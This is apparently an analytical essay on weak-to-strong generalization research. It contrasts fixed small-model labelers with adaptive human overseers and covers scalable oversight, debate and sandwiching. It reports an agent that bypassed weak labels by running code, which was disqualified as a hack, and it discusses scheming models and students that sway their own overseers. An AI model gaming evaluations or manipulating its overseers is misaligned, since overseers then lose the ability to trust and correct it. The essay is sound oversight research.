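# Fixed small-model labelers and adaptive human overseers in weak-to-strong experiments

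## How weak-to-strong experiments replace the human overseer with a small model

Weak-to-strong experiments are a way to study how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers train a large language model on labels from a much smaller one, then test the large model against the correct answers. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for a future system whose work nobody can fully check. When the large model is more accurate than the small one, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

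Weak-to-strong experiments address a problem with a standard method for training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's responses, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. If an assistant produces a million lines of complicated code, the people rating it can't reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so they will give high ratings to whatever looks right.

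In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) started from that example. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they scaled down both roles, replacing the human with a small model and the superhuman system with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

The large model trains to reproduce the small model's labels, mistakes included, and if it reproduced them perfectly it would do no better than the small model. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a large pretrained model has usually picked up the task already. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor then only needs to indicate the intended task rather than teach it, and even fairly bad labels might be enough for that.

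### The procedure, and where the supervisor is frozen

For each task the researchers needed a dataset with known correct answers. They then did three things:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, meaning that they trained it further on this one task. For the language tasks they used half of the dataset for this. The result is the weak supervisor.
2. They ran the weak supervisor over the other half, saved its predictions, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those predictions. The result is the strong student.
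3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the supervision is perfect.

The form of the labels varies slightly by task. On yes/no language tasks, the supervisor gives a probability, such as 0.8 for "yes". On chess puzzles, it gives the single move to which it assigns the highest probability. On pairs of chatbot responses, it gives the probability that one is better than the other.

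The supervisor's parameters stay fixed after the first step. It then labels each item in one pass, before the student starts training, and never receives the student's answers. This holds even for the chatbot comparisons, because the responses it compares come from an existing dataset, not from the student. Labels with probabilities near 0.5 do convey the supervisor's uncertainty to the student, but nobody then spends longer on those items or looks anything up.

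This report calls a supervisor of this kind a fixed labeler. An adaptive overseer is one whose next step and next label can depend on the time spent, the tools and help available, past cases, and what the student does. A person reviewing code can run it, ask the model to explain a function, ask a colleague for help, or remember which kinds of bugs they missed before. They can also be misled by a convincing explanation of code that doesn't work.

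### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success in these experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if all its labels had been correct.

In an image experiment from the same paper, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The strong student was a newer vision model called DINO, with a linear classifier on top that learned from AlexNet's labels. On 10,000 other pictures, AlexNet named the right category 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. With correct labels instead of AlexNet's, the same DINO model reached 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a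 possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%.

A higher PGR does not always mean a better classifier, because PGR is a ratio and not a level of performance. Burns and colleagues also ran the image experiment with a less capable DINO model, whose ceiling was 63.7%. That student reached 60.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. It recovered more of its gap than the more capable DINO student did, but it classified images less accurately.

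PGR can also fall when the supervisor improves, even if the student improves too, which matters for any comparison with human overseers. Suppose, hypothetically, that some form of help raised the supervisor's accuracy in the image experiment from 56.6% to 64.2%, and that the student's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.0% as a result. PGR would fall from 41.5% to about 36%, because the supervisor would have closed part of the gap itself. PGR measures what the student adds to a given set of labels, so a method that improves the labels can be useful even if PGR stays flat or falls. The student's final accuracy should therefore be reported alongside PGR.

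PGR can also fall below zero, which happens when the student does worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then had it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than the supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Computing PGR also requires correct labels, which researchers have for a benchmark but nobody would have for a task beyond human judgment.

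### The results of 2023

The original experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The models are old now, but later work still uses the numbers as the reference point.

The researchers converted 22 language datasets to yes/no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and reading comprehension. With plain fine-tuning on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model), GPT-4, the student, typically recovered about half of the gap. On these tasks, larger students did better, and so did students with larger supervisors.

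The researchers improved the results by changing how the student learns. Their "confidence loss" trains the student on a weighted mix of the supervisor's label and the student's own current prediction, with the prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the prediction rises to 75% of the weight early in training. This lets a student keep an answer it is confident in when the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was not much bigger than the supervisor. The supervisor supplied the same labels as before, so the whole improvement came from the change in the student's training.

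Results on chess were more mixed. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Training models of intermediate size in sequence, each on labels from the previous one, helped when the size gap was large.

The weakest results came from reward modeling, where the student had to learn which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment raised the share recovered to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels, and the researchers themselves called it cheating.

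Reward modeling is also the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. That seems a fair reading if "human feedback" means a rater who clicks through comparisons, seeing each one once, since such a rater is close to a fixed labeler. It is much less clear what the 10% result implies for raters who can investigate.

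### How researchers use the setup now

The experiment has changed little since. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats it with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out mathematically which of several weak supervisors a given student should learn from, and show that the supervisors' accuracy is not enough to decide this. Jeon and colleagues train their student on a blend of several small models and vary the proportions during training, but the small models themselves stay fixed.

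The weak-to-strong setup has also become a test problem for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a supervisor of half a billion parameters with a student of four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chatbot-preference dataset and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in another five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

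In one of the four human-tuned methods, the student learns to write critiques that help the weak teacher. In the other three, the student receives the teacher's labels once and learns what it can from them. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nevertheless says without qualification that the weak model "stands in for humans".

### Why a model, and which differences the researchers named

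Researchers use a model in the human's place mostly for practical reasons. Burns and colleagues point out that the experiment works with any pair of a weaker and a stronger model, so researchers can vary the gap between them and don't need access to the most expensive systems. It also works on any task that has a dataset, and it gives results quickly because it involves no human participants. They add that success would be immediately useful, since aligning a model with only weak supervision would be cheaper than collecting good labels.

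Replacing human overseers with a small model saves considerable human labor. In the chess experiments, a small model labelled 50,000 puzzles per run, while an early experiment with human overseers had ten participants and 100 questions for each of two tasks.

Burns and colleagues were open about the limits of the analogy and named two "disanalogies" that remained:

- Imitation saliency: future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so copying a human supervisor's mistakes may come more easily to them than copying a small model's mistakes came to GPT-4.
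- Pretraining leakage: GPT-4's pretraining text already contained human-level performance on tasks like these, whereas superhuman skills may never appear in any text and may be harder to draw out.

The researchers wrote that the first may inflate performance and the second could make their results "overly optimistic".

They also tested how much it could matter if the student could easily copy the supervisor, by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the headline results depend on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy. The evidence on leakage is more reassuring. DINO had seen no category labels before the image experiment but still recovered 41.5% of the gap.

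The list does not include the supervisor's inability to adapt. The closest remark is that small models' errors may differ in kind from those people will make. The paper suggests checking the analogy by having third-grade children label data for the strongest models. That would be a good test of whether human errors behave like small-model errors, but a child who labels each item once is still a fixed labeler.

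The use of a fixed labeler seems deliberate. The researchers describe their approach as "complementary" to methods in which the weak supervisor interacts with the strong model to produce better labels. Their experiment isolates the problem of getting more out of the available labels from the problem of improving them, which is sensible for a first study. But it is risky to treat the result as a forecast of human oversight. Real overseers would presumably use both approaches, and the gains may not simply add up, because a strong model that interacts with its supervisor can influence its own labels.

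### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The line of research that improves the labels goes by the name of scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to supervise models reliably, with labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models pass human level. In practice this usually means giving the overseer help, often from AI. (Some authors use the term more loosely. For Anthropic in 2026 it covers the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people, weak-to-strong training included.)

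To test such methods before superhuman models exist, Bowman and colleagues took up a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only evaluate the results at the end. In Bowman and colleagues' example, people with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. The model's training data contains far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also many outdated and false claims. The non-experts might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent reasons.

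A fixed labeler cannot ask a model follow-up questions as a human overseer can, because each question depends on the previous answer. In the first experiment of this kind, by Bowman and colleagues, people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and they scored higher than either they or the assistant did alone. Participants could question the assistant however they liked but could not retrain it, and the experiment used known answers in place of experts. The human therefore adapted while the model stayed fixed, the reverse of weak-to-strong experiments, in which the model learns from a fixed supervisor. If humans oversaw a model during training, both would change at once.

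A small model is a pessimistic stand-in for the human overseer if the results understate what real human oversight would achieve, and an optimistic one if they overstate it. The two disanalogies that Burns and colleagues named both suggest that it is optimistic. It is not obvious which way the small model's lack of adaptivity biases the results. A reviewer who can run the code will give better labels than one who can't, but a reviewer whom the student can persuade may give worse ones, with mistakes that favor the student.

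## Oversight strategies that a fixed labeler cannot represent

A weak supervisor can be static in three ways, and the small models in the original weak-to-strong experiments were static in all of them:

- Fixed parameters: nothing that happens during labeling changes the supervisor, so it learns nothing from one item that it could use on the next.
- Single pass: the supervisor runs once on each item and outputs a label. It can't spend longer on the hard items.
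- Isolation: the labels don't depend on anything the student says or does.

An experiment can keep the overseer's parameters fixed and drop the other restrictions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used language models with fixed parameters as judges of a stronger model's work. Each judge read the stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem, along with its arguments for that solution, and could work through the problem before giving a verdict.

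The same is true of the weak supervisor in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which acts as a critic. In each round of training, the strong model answers a set of questions and the small model comments on the answers. The strong model then learns to answer without the comments as it would have with them. In the next round, the small model comments on the updated model's new answers, so its feedback changes even though the small model itself stays the same.

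Human overseers can work under some of these restrictions without the others. Someone who rates chatbot responses from an existing dataset, at ten seconds each, spends about the same effort on every item and has no contact with the model in training, but over a week they may well get better at it or more careless. So whether a result from a "frozen" supervisor is evidence about interactive oversight depends on which restrictions the experiment kept.

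### A function and a policy

Formally, a fixed labeler is a function *f* from items to labels:

y = f(x)

Here x is an item, such as a code change, and y is a label, such as a probability of 0.8 that the change is correct. The same item always gets the same label, regardless of what came before it or what the student is doing. Researchers can therefore label the items in any order and then delete the supervisor without affecting training.

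An adaptive overseer is a policy π, a rule for choosing the next action from everything seen so far:

aₜ = π(x, hₜ)

The action aₜ can be to think longer, run a tool, question the student, split the task, ask a colleague, decline, give a label, or reopen an old label. The history hₜ contains the overseer's earlier actions and their results, on this item and previous ones. If the overseer runs a test, the next action can depend on the result.

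A fixed labeler is the special case in which the policy ignores the history and always gives a label as its first action. The best adaptive overseer is therefore, in principle, at least as good as the best fixed labeler, because it could ignore its extra options. But a person or model may use those options badly, and questioning the student exposes the overseer to the student's influence.

Questioning the student also makes the labels depend on its current parameters, because those parameters determine its replies. Training the student can therefore change the labels, so researchers can no longer save them all in advance. The performance gap recovered (PGR) also becomes harder to define, because an adaptive overseer's accuracy depends on the time limit, the tools and the student.

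A language model can use information about earlier cases without any change to its parameters. If researchers put notes on those cases into its prompt, its labels may change from week to week. Fixed parameters rule out learning only if the model also labels each item in isolation, as the supervisors in Burns et al. did.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which studies human oversight in the workplace, similarly models oversight as a control loop in which a person observes a system, decides what to do, intervenes, and adjusts to the effects. One loop can sit inside another. For example, an operator who notices a risk they can't deal with reports it to someone who can, such as the developer.

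### One code change, two supervisors

Suppose an AI coding agent, the strong student here, submits a 400-line change to how an online shop calculates refunds. A one-pass classifier assigns the change a 0.8 probability of being correct. Given the same lines next month, it will return 0.8 again.

A human reviewer reads the change and slows down at thirty lines on partial refunds. They run the tests, which pass, but notice that no test covers an order paid partly with a voucher. They ask the agent why it rounds each item separately, and the answer sounds reasonable but doesn't settle the matter. So they split the change in two, approve the half that only renames things, and ask a colleague in the payments team about the rest. The colleague is away, so the reviewer sets the case aside. A week later they hear that rounding each item separately has cost the shop money before. They reject the second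 half and adopt a new rule that refund code needs a voucher test. Then they reopen two changes they approved last month under the old rule.

Giving a label is the only one of these things the classifier can do. The table shows what prevents it from doing the others.

| Action | Restriction that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Think longer | Single pass |
| Run a tool | Single pass: the label comes before any test result could |
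| Question the student | Isolation, and also single pass, since there is no later step in which to use the answer |
| Split the task | Single pass |
| Ask a colleague | Single pass |
| Decline | None of the three; the experiment simply asks for a label on every item |
| Reopen an old label | Fixed parameters: a supervisor that has learned nothing gives the same label again |

Answering in a single pass rules out most of the strategies that a fixed labeler cannot represent. Researchers can lift that restriction without retraining the supervisor by letting it reason at length or call tools before it answers, though a small model may not benefit from this.

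Declining to judge is the strategy that weak-to-strong experiments can most closely reproduce. One of the methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand trains the student only on labels about which the weak model was confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a second network to predict, from the weak model's internal activations, whether each label is correct, and then trains the student only on labels that this network predicts are correct. But both methods discard the doubtful items for good, while the reviewer in the example comes back to the doubtful half of the change with better information. Declining is much more useful to an overseer who can return to a case or pass it to someone else.

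Asking a colleague also has a rough equivalent, because the blend of small models that Jeon and colleagues used is a little like polling a team. But the reviewer asks only the one colleague who knows about payments, and only after noticing a payments problem.

In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, an AI agent made unplanned use of a tool. On a dataset that required a model to predict whether a piece of code was correct, the agent realised it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer. The team disqualified the entry as a hack. This was the right decision within the experiment, because the aim was to find out what a student can learn from weak labels and the agent had bypassed them, but running the code is one of the first things a careful reviewer would do.

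Programmers who review AI-written code report using many of the strategies in the table. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), some said they now run such changes on their own machines and inspect the tests, because generated tests can look thorough while missing important cases. In the same survey, 119 respondents (59.5%) described asking for things like a human explanation of the change, a statement of which parts AI wrote, or a person who will be responsible for the code. One wrote that they "no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass". Another 18 mentioned using an AI tool as an additional reviewer or to sort incoming changes. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported that passing tests and a plausible explanation were not enough on their own for them to approve AI-written code.

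The small model should, however, be compared with real reviewers rather than ideal ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that code reviews today tend to be brief and end in quick approval. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 people who oversaw coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

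The table is also incomplete, because it covers only what an overseer can do with finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identified four kinds of oversight among developers who use software agents:

- setting instructions and limits before the agent starts
- planning the work together with the agent
- watching the agent and interrupting it if necessary
- reviewing and correcting the result

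Labels correspond only to the last of these. In the refund example, the reviewer could have told the agent at the outset to leave the rounding code alone, and would then have had nothing to puzzle over. A more flexible supervisor would not be enough to add this kind of early instruction to a standard weak-to-strong experiment, because the items come from an existing dataset and the supervisor cannot influence what the student produces.

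### Why the early experiments left interaction out

Burns and colleagues remarked that researchers could also use their setup to compare scalable oversight methods. In a post on the forum LessWrong soon after the paper came out, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) explained that its smallest supervisors, at about the level of GPT-2, could not have taken part in such a comparison.

Weak-to-strong training is most interesting when the gap between supervisor and student is large, but interactive oversight needs a weak model that can at least follow basic instructions. A judge that can't understand the question can't learn anything from an argument about the answer. In 2023, they wrote, even good models were only barely capable enough. Any supervisor that could take part was therefore too close to the best available model to leave a large gap. A GPT-2-level supervisor left a very large gap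 below GPT-4 but was far too weak for any interactive method.

They concluded that researchers should probably keep studying the two problems in somewhat different settings for now, though they did not consider this a good permanent arrangement. They saw the two approaches as part of a single research direction and thought researchers should mix them freely. In one combination they suggested, a human rater asks the model to criticise two responses, then chooses between them and states how confident they are in the choice. The reward model trains only on the confident comparisons. The rater can therefore question the student and, by reporting low confidence, in effect decline to label a comparison.

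The explanation was good in 2023, but small models have become much more capable since. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison. For each level they looked for the smallest reliable open model, counting a model as reliable only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval met the threshold.

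| What the task requires | Smallest open model to clear an 80% bar | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 4 billion parameters | 80% |
| One tool call | 3 billion | 98% |
| Two tool calls in sequence | None (2 billion at a 70% bar) | 82% |
| Branching on an intermediate result | None, even at a 60% bar | 51% |
| Combining sources that conflict | None, even at a 60% bar | 42% |
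| Long planning under constraints | None, even at a 60% bar | 10% |

So the capability floor no longer rules out simple interaction. A model with three or four billion parameters can follow instructions and call a tool, and it still leaves a large gap, because the strongest models have improved a great deal as well. But an adaptive overseer also has to branch on intermediate results, for example by approving a change if the tests pass and questioning its author if they fail. None of the open models did this reliably. A small supervisor can now carry out many of the actions in the catalogue, but it probably can't be trusted to choose between them. (The AgentFloor tasks are lookups in an artificial database, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewing code.)

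Even a model that can take part in an exchange may not benefit from it. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes tournaments in which pairs of AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Six of seven judge models ranked the four debaters in the same order. The weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could hardly distinguish them, apparently because it handled long texts and followed instructions poorly. One of Elasky and colleagues' judges, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from hearing a critic of the proposed solution, and checked the solution less often afterward. Human judges may be different, given the main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

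Small models might be more useful as critics than as labelers, because a critic doesn't have to decide who is right. Jin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model comment on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 60 competition mathematics problems. On a single attempt, the small model alone solved 40% of the problems and the larger one solved 71.7%. With the small model's comments, the larger one solved 75%, a gain of two problems.

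The gain was bigger on a test of following detailed instructions, which used a different pair of models. Given 16 attempts at each task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without comments and on 90.8% with them. But when the researchers deliberately reused comments that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the figure was still 88.0%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the chance to revise, and little from what the small model wrote. The training version of the method also keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct, so it depends on someone who can check the answers.

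The choice of supervisor in newer weak-to-strong experiments doesn't yet reflect what small models can do. Wen and colleagues said they picked their half-billion-parameter model because it left a substantial gap, beat chance on the tasks, and was small enough for fast experiments. They did not list the ability to converse with the student as a reason.

### An interactive stand-in

In 2022, the year before the first weak-to-strong experiments, Samuel Bowman proposed "artificial sandwiching", which replaces the non-expert human with a language model that is too limited to solve the task alone but can still question a stronger model. Sandwiching with real people is slow, since researchers usually need several weeks to set up an experiment and each question takes a participant at least tens of minutes of hard thinking.

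In one of Bowman's examples, a small chat model judges debates about exam questions between two more capable models, one of which argues for a wrong answer. In another, a model that can take in only a little text at a time has to answer a question about a long document by cross-examining a model that can take in more but isn't always trustworthy. Once a setup like this works, researchers can test a new oversight strategy in a few hours. Bowman added that the weak model still has to be good enough to make a real attempt at the human's role, which is the same capability floor.

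In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later ran experiments of this kind on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind. They used weaker language models in place of human judges on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. In the consultancy condition, a single AI system tries to convince the judge of an answer, and the judge asks it questions. The judge therefore works neither in a single pass nor in isolation, and the experiment requires no human participants.

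Bowman pointed out a problem with his own proposal. If the weak and strong models differ only in ability, the weak model's best strategy is to ask the strong model to do the task and accept the result unchecked. To learn anything about oversight, researchers may have to give the strong model a reason to mislead, as debate does by assigning one side the wrong answer. One commenter proposed a chess version, in which a strong player advises a weak one but sometimes recommends a random move or a subtly losing one. Bowman was unsure whether learning from an adviser who is sometimes wrong is a problem specific to alignment.

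Another commenter thought the debate example left out the most interesting part of sandwiching, which was getting information about goals from a person into an AI system. A debate about an exam question avoids this problem because the correct answer is in an answer key and doesn't depend on what the judge wants.

This objection seems right, and it also applies to fixed labelers, though perhaps less strongly. In weak-to-strong training, the student has to infer the supervisor's intended task from the labels, but the researchers chose that task in advance and already have the correct answers. In the refund example, by contrast, somebody has to decide whether rounding should favour the shop or the customer. No test can settle that, and the reviewer may never have thought about it before seeing the code.

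The commenter also suggested that researchers could remedy this by giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt, letting it interact with the large model, and checking whether the large model ends up doing what the prompt describes. For instance, the prompt might require that refunds always round in the customer's favour, and the researchers would look at how the large model writes refund code afterwards. This would test whether the small model can convey a goal to the large model, but not how overseers form or revise their goals, because the small model is given its goal in writing from the start.

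*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model in which only the human knows what she values and only the AI system knows how good its proposals are. The AI system either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or steps in. The paper derives exactly when the AI system should defer to the human, but only for a single round with no lasting consequences. Modeling an overseer who sets a case aside, or who changes a rule and reopens old approvals, would require a version in which earlier decisions affect later ones, and that version is still an open problem.

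## When an assisted human can be treated as a more accurate fixed labeler

The reviewer of the refund code ran tests, questioned the agent, asked a colleague and waited a week. A model trained on the outcome would receive only two labels, one for the half the reviewer approved and one for the half they rejected. The training data would not include how the reviewer reached those decisions.

The best defence of the fixed labeler is that the student learns from labels, so time, tools and help from AI matter only because they make more of the labels correct. Researchers can therefore measure how accurate people become with assistance, then rerun the weak-to-strong experiment with a small model of that accuracy. If assistance raises people from 60% to 75%, a small model that is right 75% of the time can take their place.

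### Improving the overseer and generalizing beyond the overseer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues call scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization "orthogonal" approaches to the same problem, since scalable oversight improves the labels and weak-to-strong generalization gets more out of poor ones. Because both methods aim to produce a well-trained model, the researchers propose comparing how well each performs in sandwiching experiments. A weaker language model can play the human, provided it is the only model trained on correct labels.

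They restrict this to models that are not scheming, meaning models that don't deliberately undermine their overseers' attempts to evaluate and control them. For scheming models, they propose a harder test in which one team builds models that try to defeat an oversight method and another team has to show that the method still works.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the original OpenAI paper, made a similar case in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). Either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but Leike expected developers to use both, and listed eight ways to combine them:

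1. People compare responses with AI assistance. The strongest model learns a reward model from their comparisons, and developers train agents with it.
2. People judge debates between AI systems. The strongest model learns from these verdicts how to judge new debates.
3. Developers break a task down into parts too small to split further. A reward model trained on human preferences supervises those parts.
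4. A model first learns from human demonstrations or feedback by weak-to-strong methods, then takes part in a scalable oversight procedure.
5. A model first trains under scalable oversight, then by weak-to-strong methods.
6. People use scalable oversight where they can evaluate the work, and rely on generalization where they can't or where labels are very scarce.
7. Developers train a model with scalable oversight and check it with a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods.
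8. Developers train a model with such a reward model, then see whether people who use the trained model as an assistant can find problems in its behavior.

The defence of the fixed labeler fits some of these much better than others. In the first two, assisted people can finish a dataset before the strong model starts to learn from it. In the fourth and the eighth, the trained model helps the people overseeing AI, so their judgments depend on what it has learned.

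Leike also added up what the approaches might contribute. The target was a model needing up to 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much pretraining compute as a human-level one. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover another one or two, which would leave one or two for scalable oversight and other techniques. Leike called the total a rough educated guess. Adding the contributions makes sense only if an improvement in the overseer carries over almost fully to the student.

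A small experiment suggests that much of the labeler's gain in accuracy may not carry over to the student. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model of 1.8 billion parameters judge proposed answers to science exam questions. When a larger model supplied background knowledge for each question, the small model's accuracy rose 7.3 points, from 67.6% to 74.9%. The student trained on its labels also improved, consistent with the argument, but by only 2.2 points, from 82.6% to 84.8%.

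*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) also reports better results on OpenAI's language tasks after a weak model learned with help from a strong model's debate arguments. Elasky and colleagues go furthest in this direction, evaluating debate more as a way to produce reward labels than as a way to help people.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has two steps. It first replaces the adaptive overseer's policy π with a function *g*, which simply lists the labels that the overseer ended up giving. It then replaces *g* with any other labeler of the same accuracy. These steps rest on three premises:

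- The overseer settles the labels before training. If not, there is no final list to save.
- The overseer's errors do not depend on the student. If they do, each student needs its own list.
- Accuracy summarizes the labels. If it doesn't, two equally accurate labelers can produce students of different quality.

If accuracy is a poor summary of assisted humans' labels but the other two premises hold, researchers can't use a small model of matching accuracy in their place. They can still collect labels from assisted people once and train any number of students on them. If the labels depend on the student or keep changing during training, saved labels won't work either, and the experiment needs an overseer who is present while the student learns.

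### Labels of equal accuracy, different students

Burns and colleagues tested in an appendix whether accuracy is enough. They started with a simplified case in which the supervisor and student were both linear classifiers trained on a larger model's internal features for science exam questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every decision the supervisor made, including its mistakes. The student performed hardly better than the supervisor.

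They then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to one supervisor's own labels, and the student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, having removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's mistakes.

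Random errors make the labels on similar questions inconsistent. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of similar questions still have the right label, and a student that treats similar questions alike will learn the majority answer. If a supervisor is wrong about every question of a certain kind, its labels on those questions are consistent, so the student can't detect the error from the labels alone.

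On the full language tasks, Burns and colleagues again started from correct labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong. They varied which ones they flipped:

- random items
- the longest items
- the shortest items
- the items on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- the items on which that model was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between these sets, although all of them had the same accuracy. During training, a student given errors from a real weak model often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. It learned them much faster when they were on the longest items. When the errors were random, it often kept improving until the end of training.

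In the test where every prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, PGR fell almost to zero, even though every item kept the same label. The only change was that the student could now predict the labels easily. So even a complete list of the labels doesn't determine how well the student will do, because the result also depends on how easily that student can imitate the errors.

A supervisor's accuracy would fully determine its student's accuracy if the student copied every label. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* that the student's performance converges to the supervisor's as their disagreement shrinks to zero. But a student that copied every label would show no weak-to-strong generalization, because it can only outperform its supervisor by disagreeing with it. How useful those disagreements are depends on where the supervisor is wrong.

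### Which errors the student inherits

Li and Cai turn this into an equation for a simple type of student, one that fits the labels as well as it can with a fixed set of features. They split the supervisor's error into a part that those features can express and a part that they can't. The student inherits the first and filters out the second:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor

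The floor is the error that the student would make even with correct labels, and all errors are mean squared errors. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Across many simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. These results come from linear students and synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to value in practice.

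*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression. The student fully copies the teacher's error in whatever it learns and suppresses the noise in the rest. The teacher's blind spots also lower the best performance the student can reach, because the student discards things it could have learned to match the teacher.

Language models show the same pattern, though less clearly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how much the supervisor's answers overlapped with the student's before training, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy. The more they overlapped, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflected the difference in accuracy between the two models. With that difference held constant, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

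The experiment also shows that students learn from what their supervisors know. On items that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on correct labels got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. On items where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. A supervisor's accuracy doesn't measure how many of its correct labels are on items the student would otherwise have gotten wrong.

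Sang and colleagues found cases in which more accurate labels produced a slightly less accurate student. Two ways of combining several weak models gave labels that were 71.4% and 71.9% accurate. The largest student reached 73.8% with the less accurate labels and 73.1% with the more accurate ones. In another comparison, a method that concentrates on difficult items raised label accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5%, while the largest student's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.9%. Differences this small could be noise, but they are a reason not to infer much from a one-point improvement in label accuracy.

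The kind of help an assisted human gets therefore matters as well as the amount. Suppose a reviewer mislabels 30 of every 100 code changes. Twenty of these errors are random slips, and the other ten are the changes that involve vouchers, which the reviewer always misjudges. Suppose also that the student averages out the random errors and copies the systematic ones.

| Help given to the reviewer | Label accuracy | Student's accuracy |
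|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| A second reading, which catches half of the slips | 80% | 90% |
| A voucher test, which corrects all ten voucher errors | 80% | 100% |

Both kinds of help add ten points of label accuracy, but the second reading doesn't improve the student, which would have averaged out those slips anyway. The effects of slips and misconceptions are less distinct in real students. But if extra time mostly removes slips and leaves misconceptions in place, using a small model of matching accuracy would make assistance look more useful to the student than it is. If a tool removes a blind spot, the small model would make assistance look less useful than it is.

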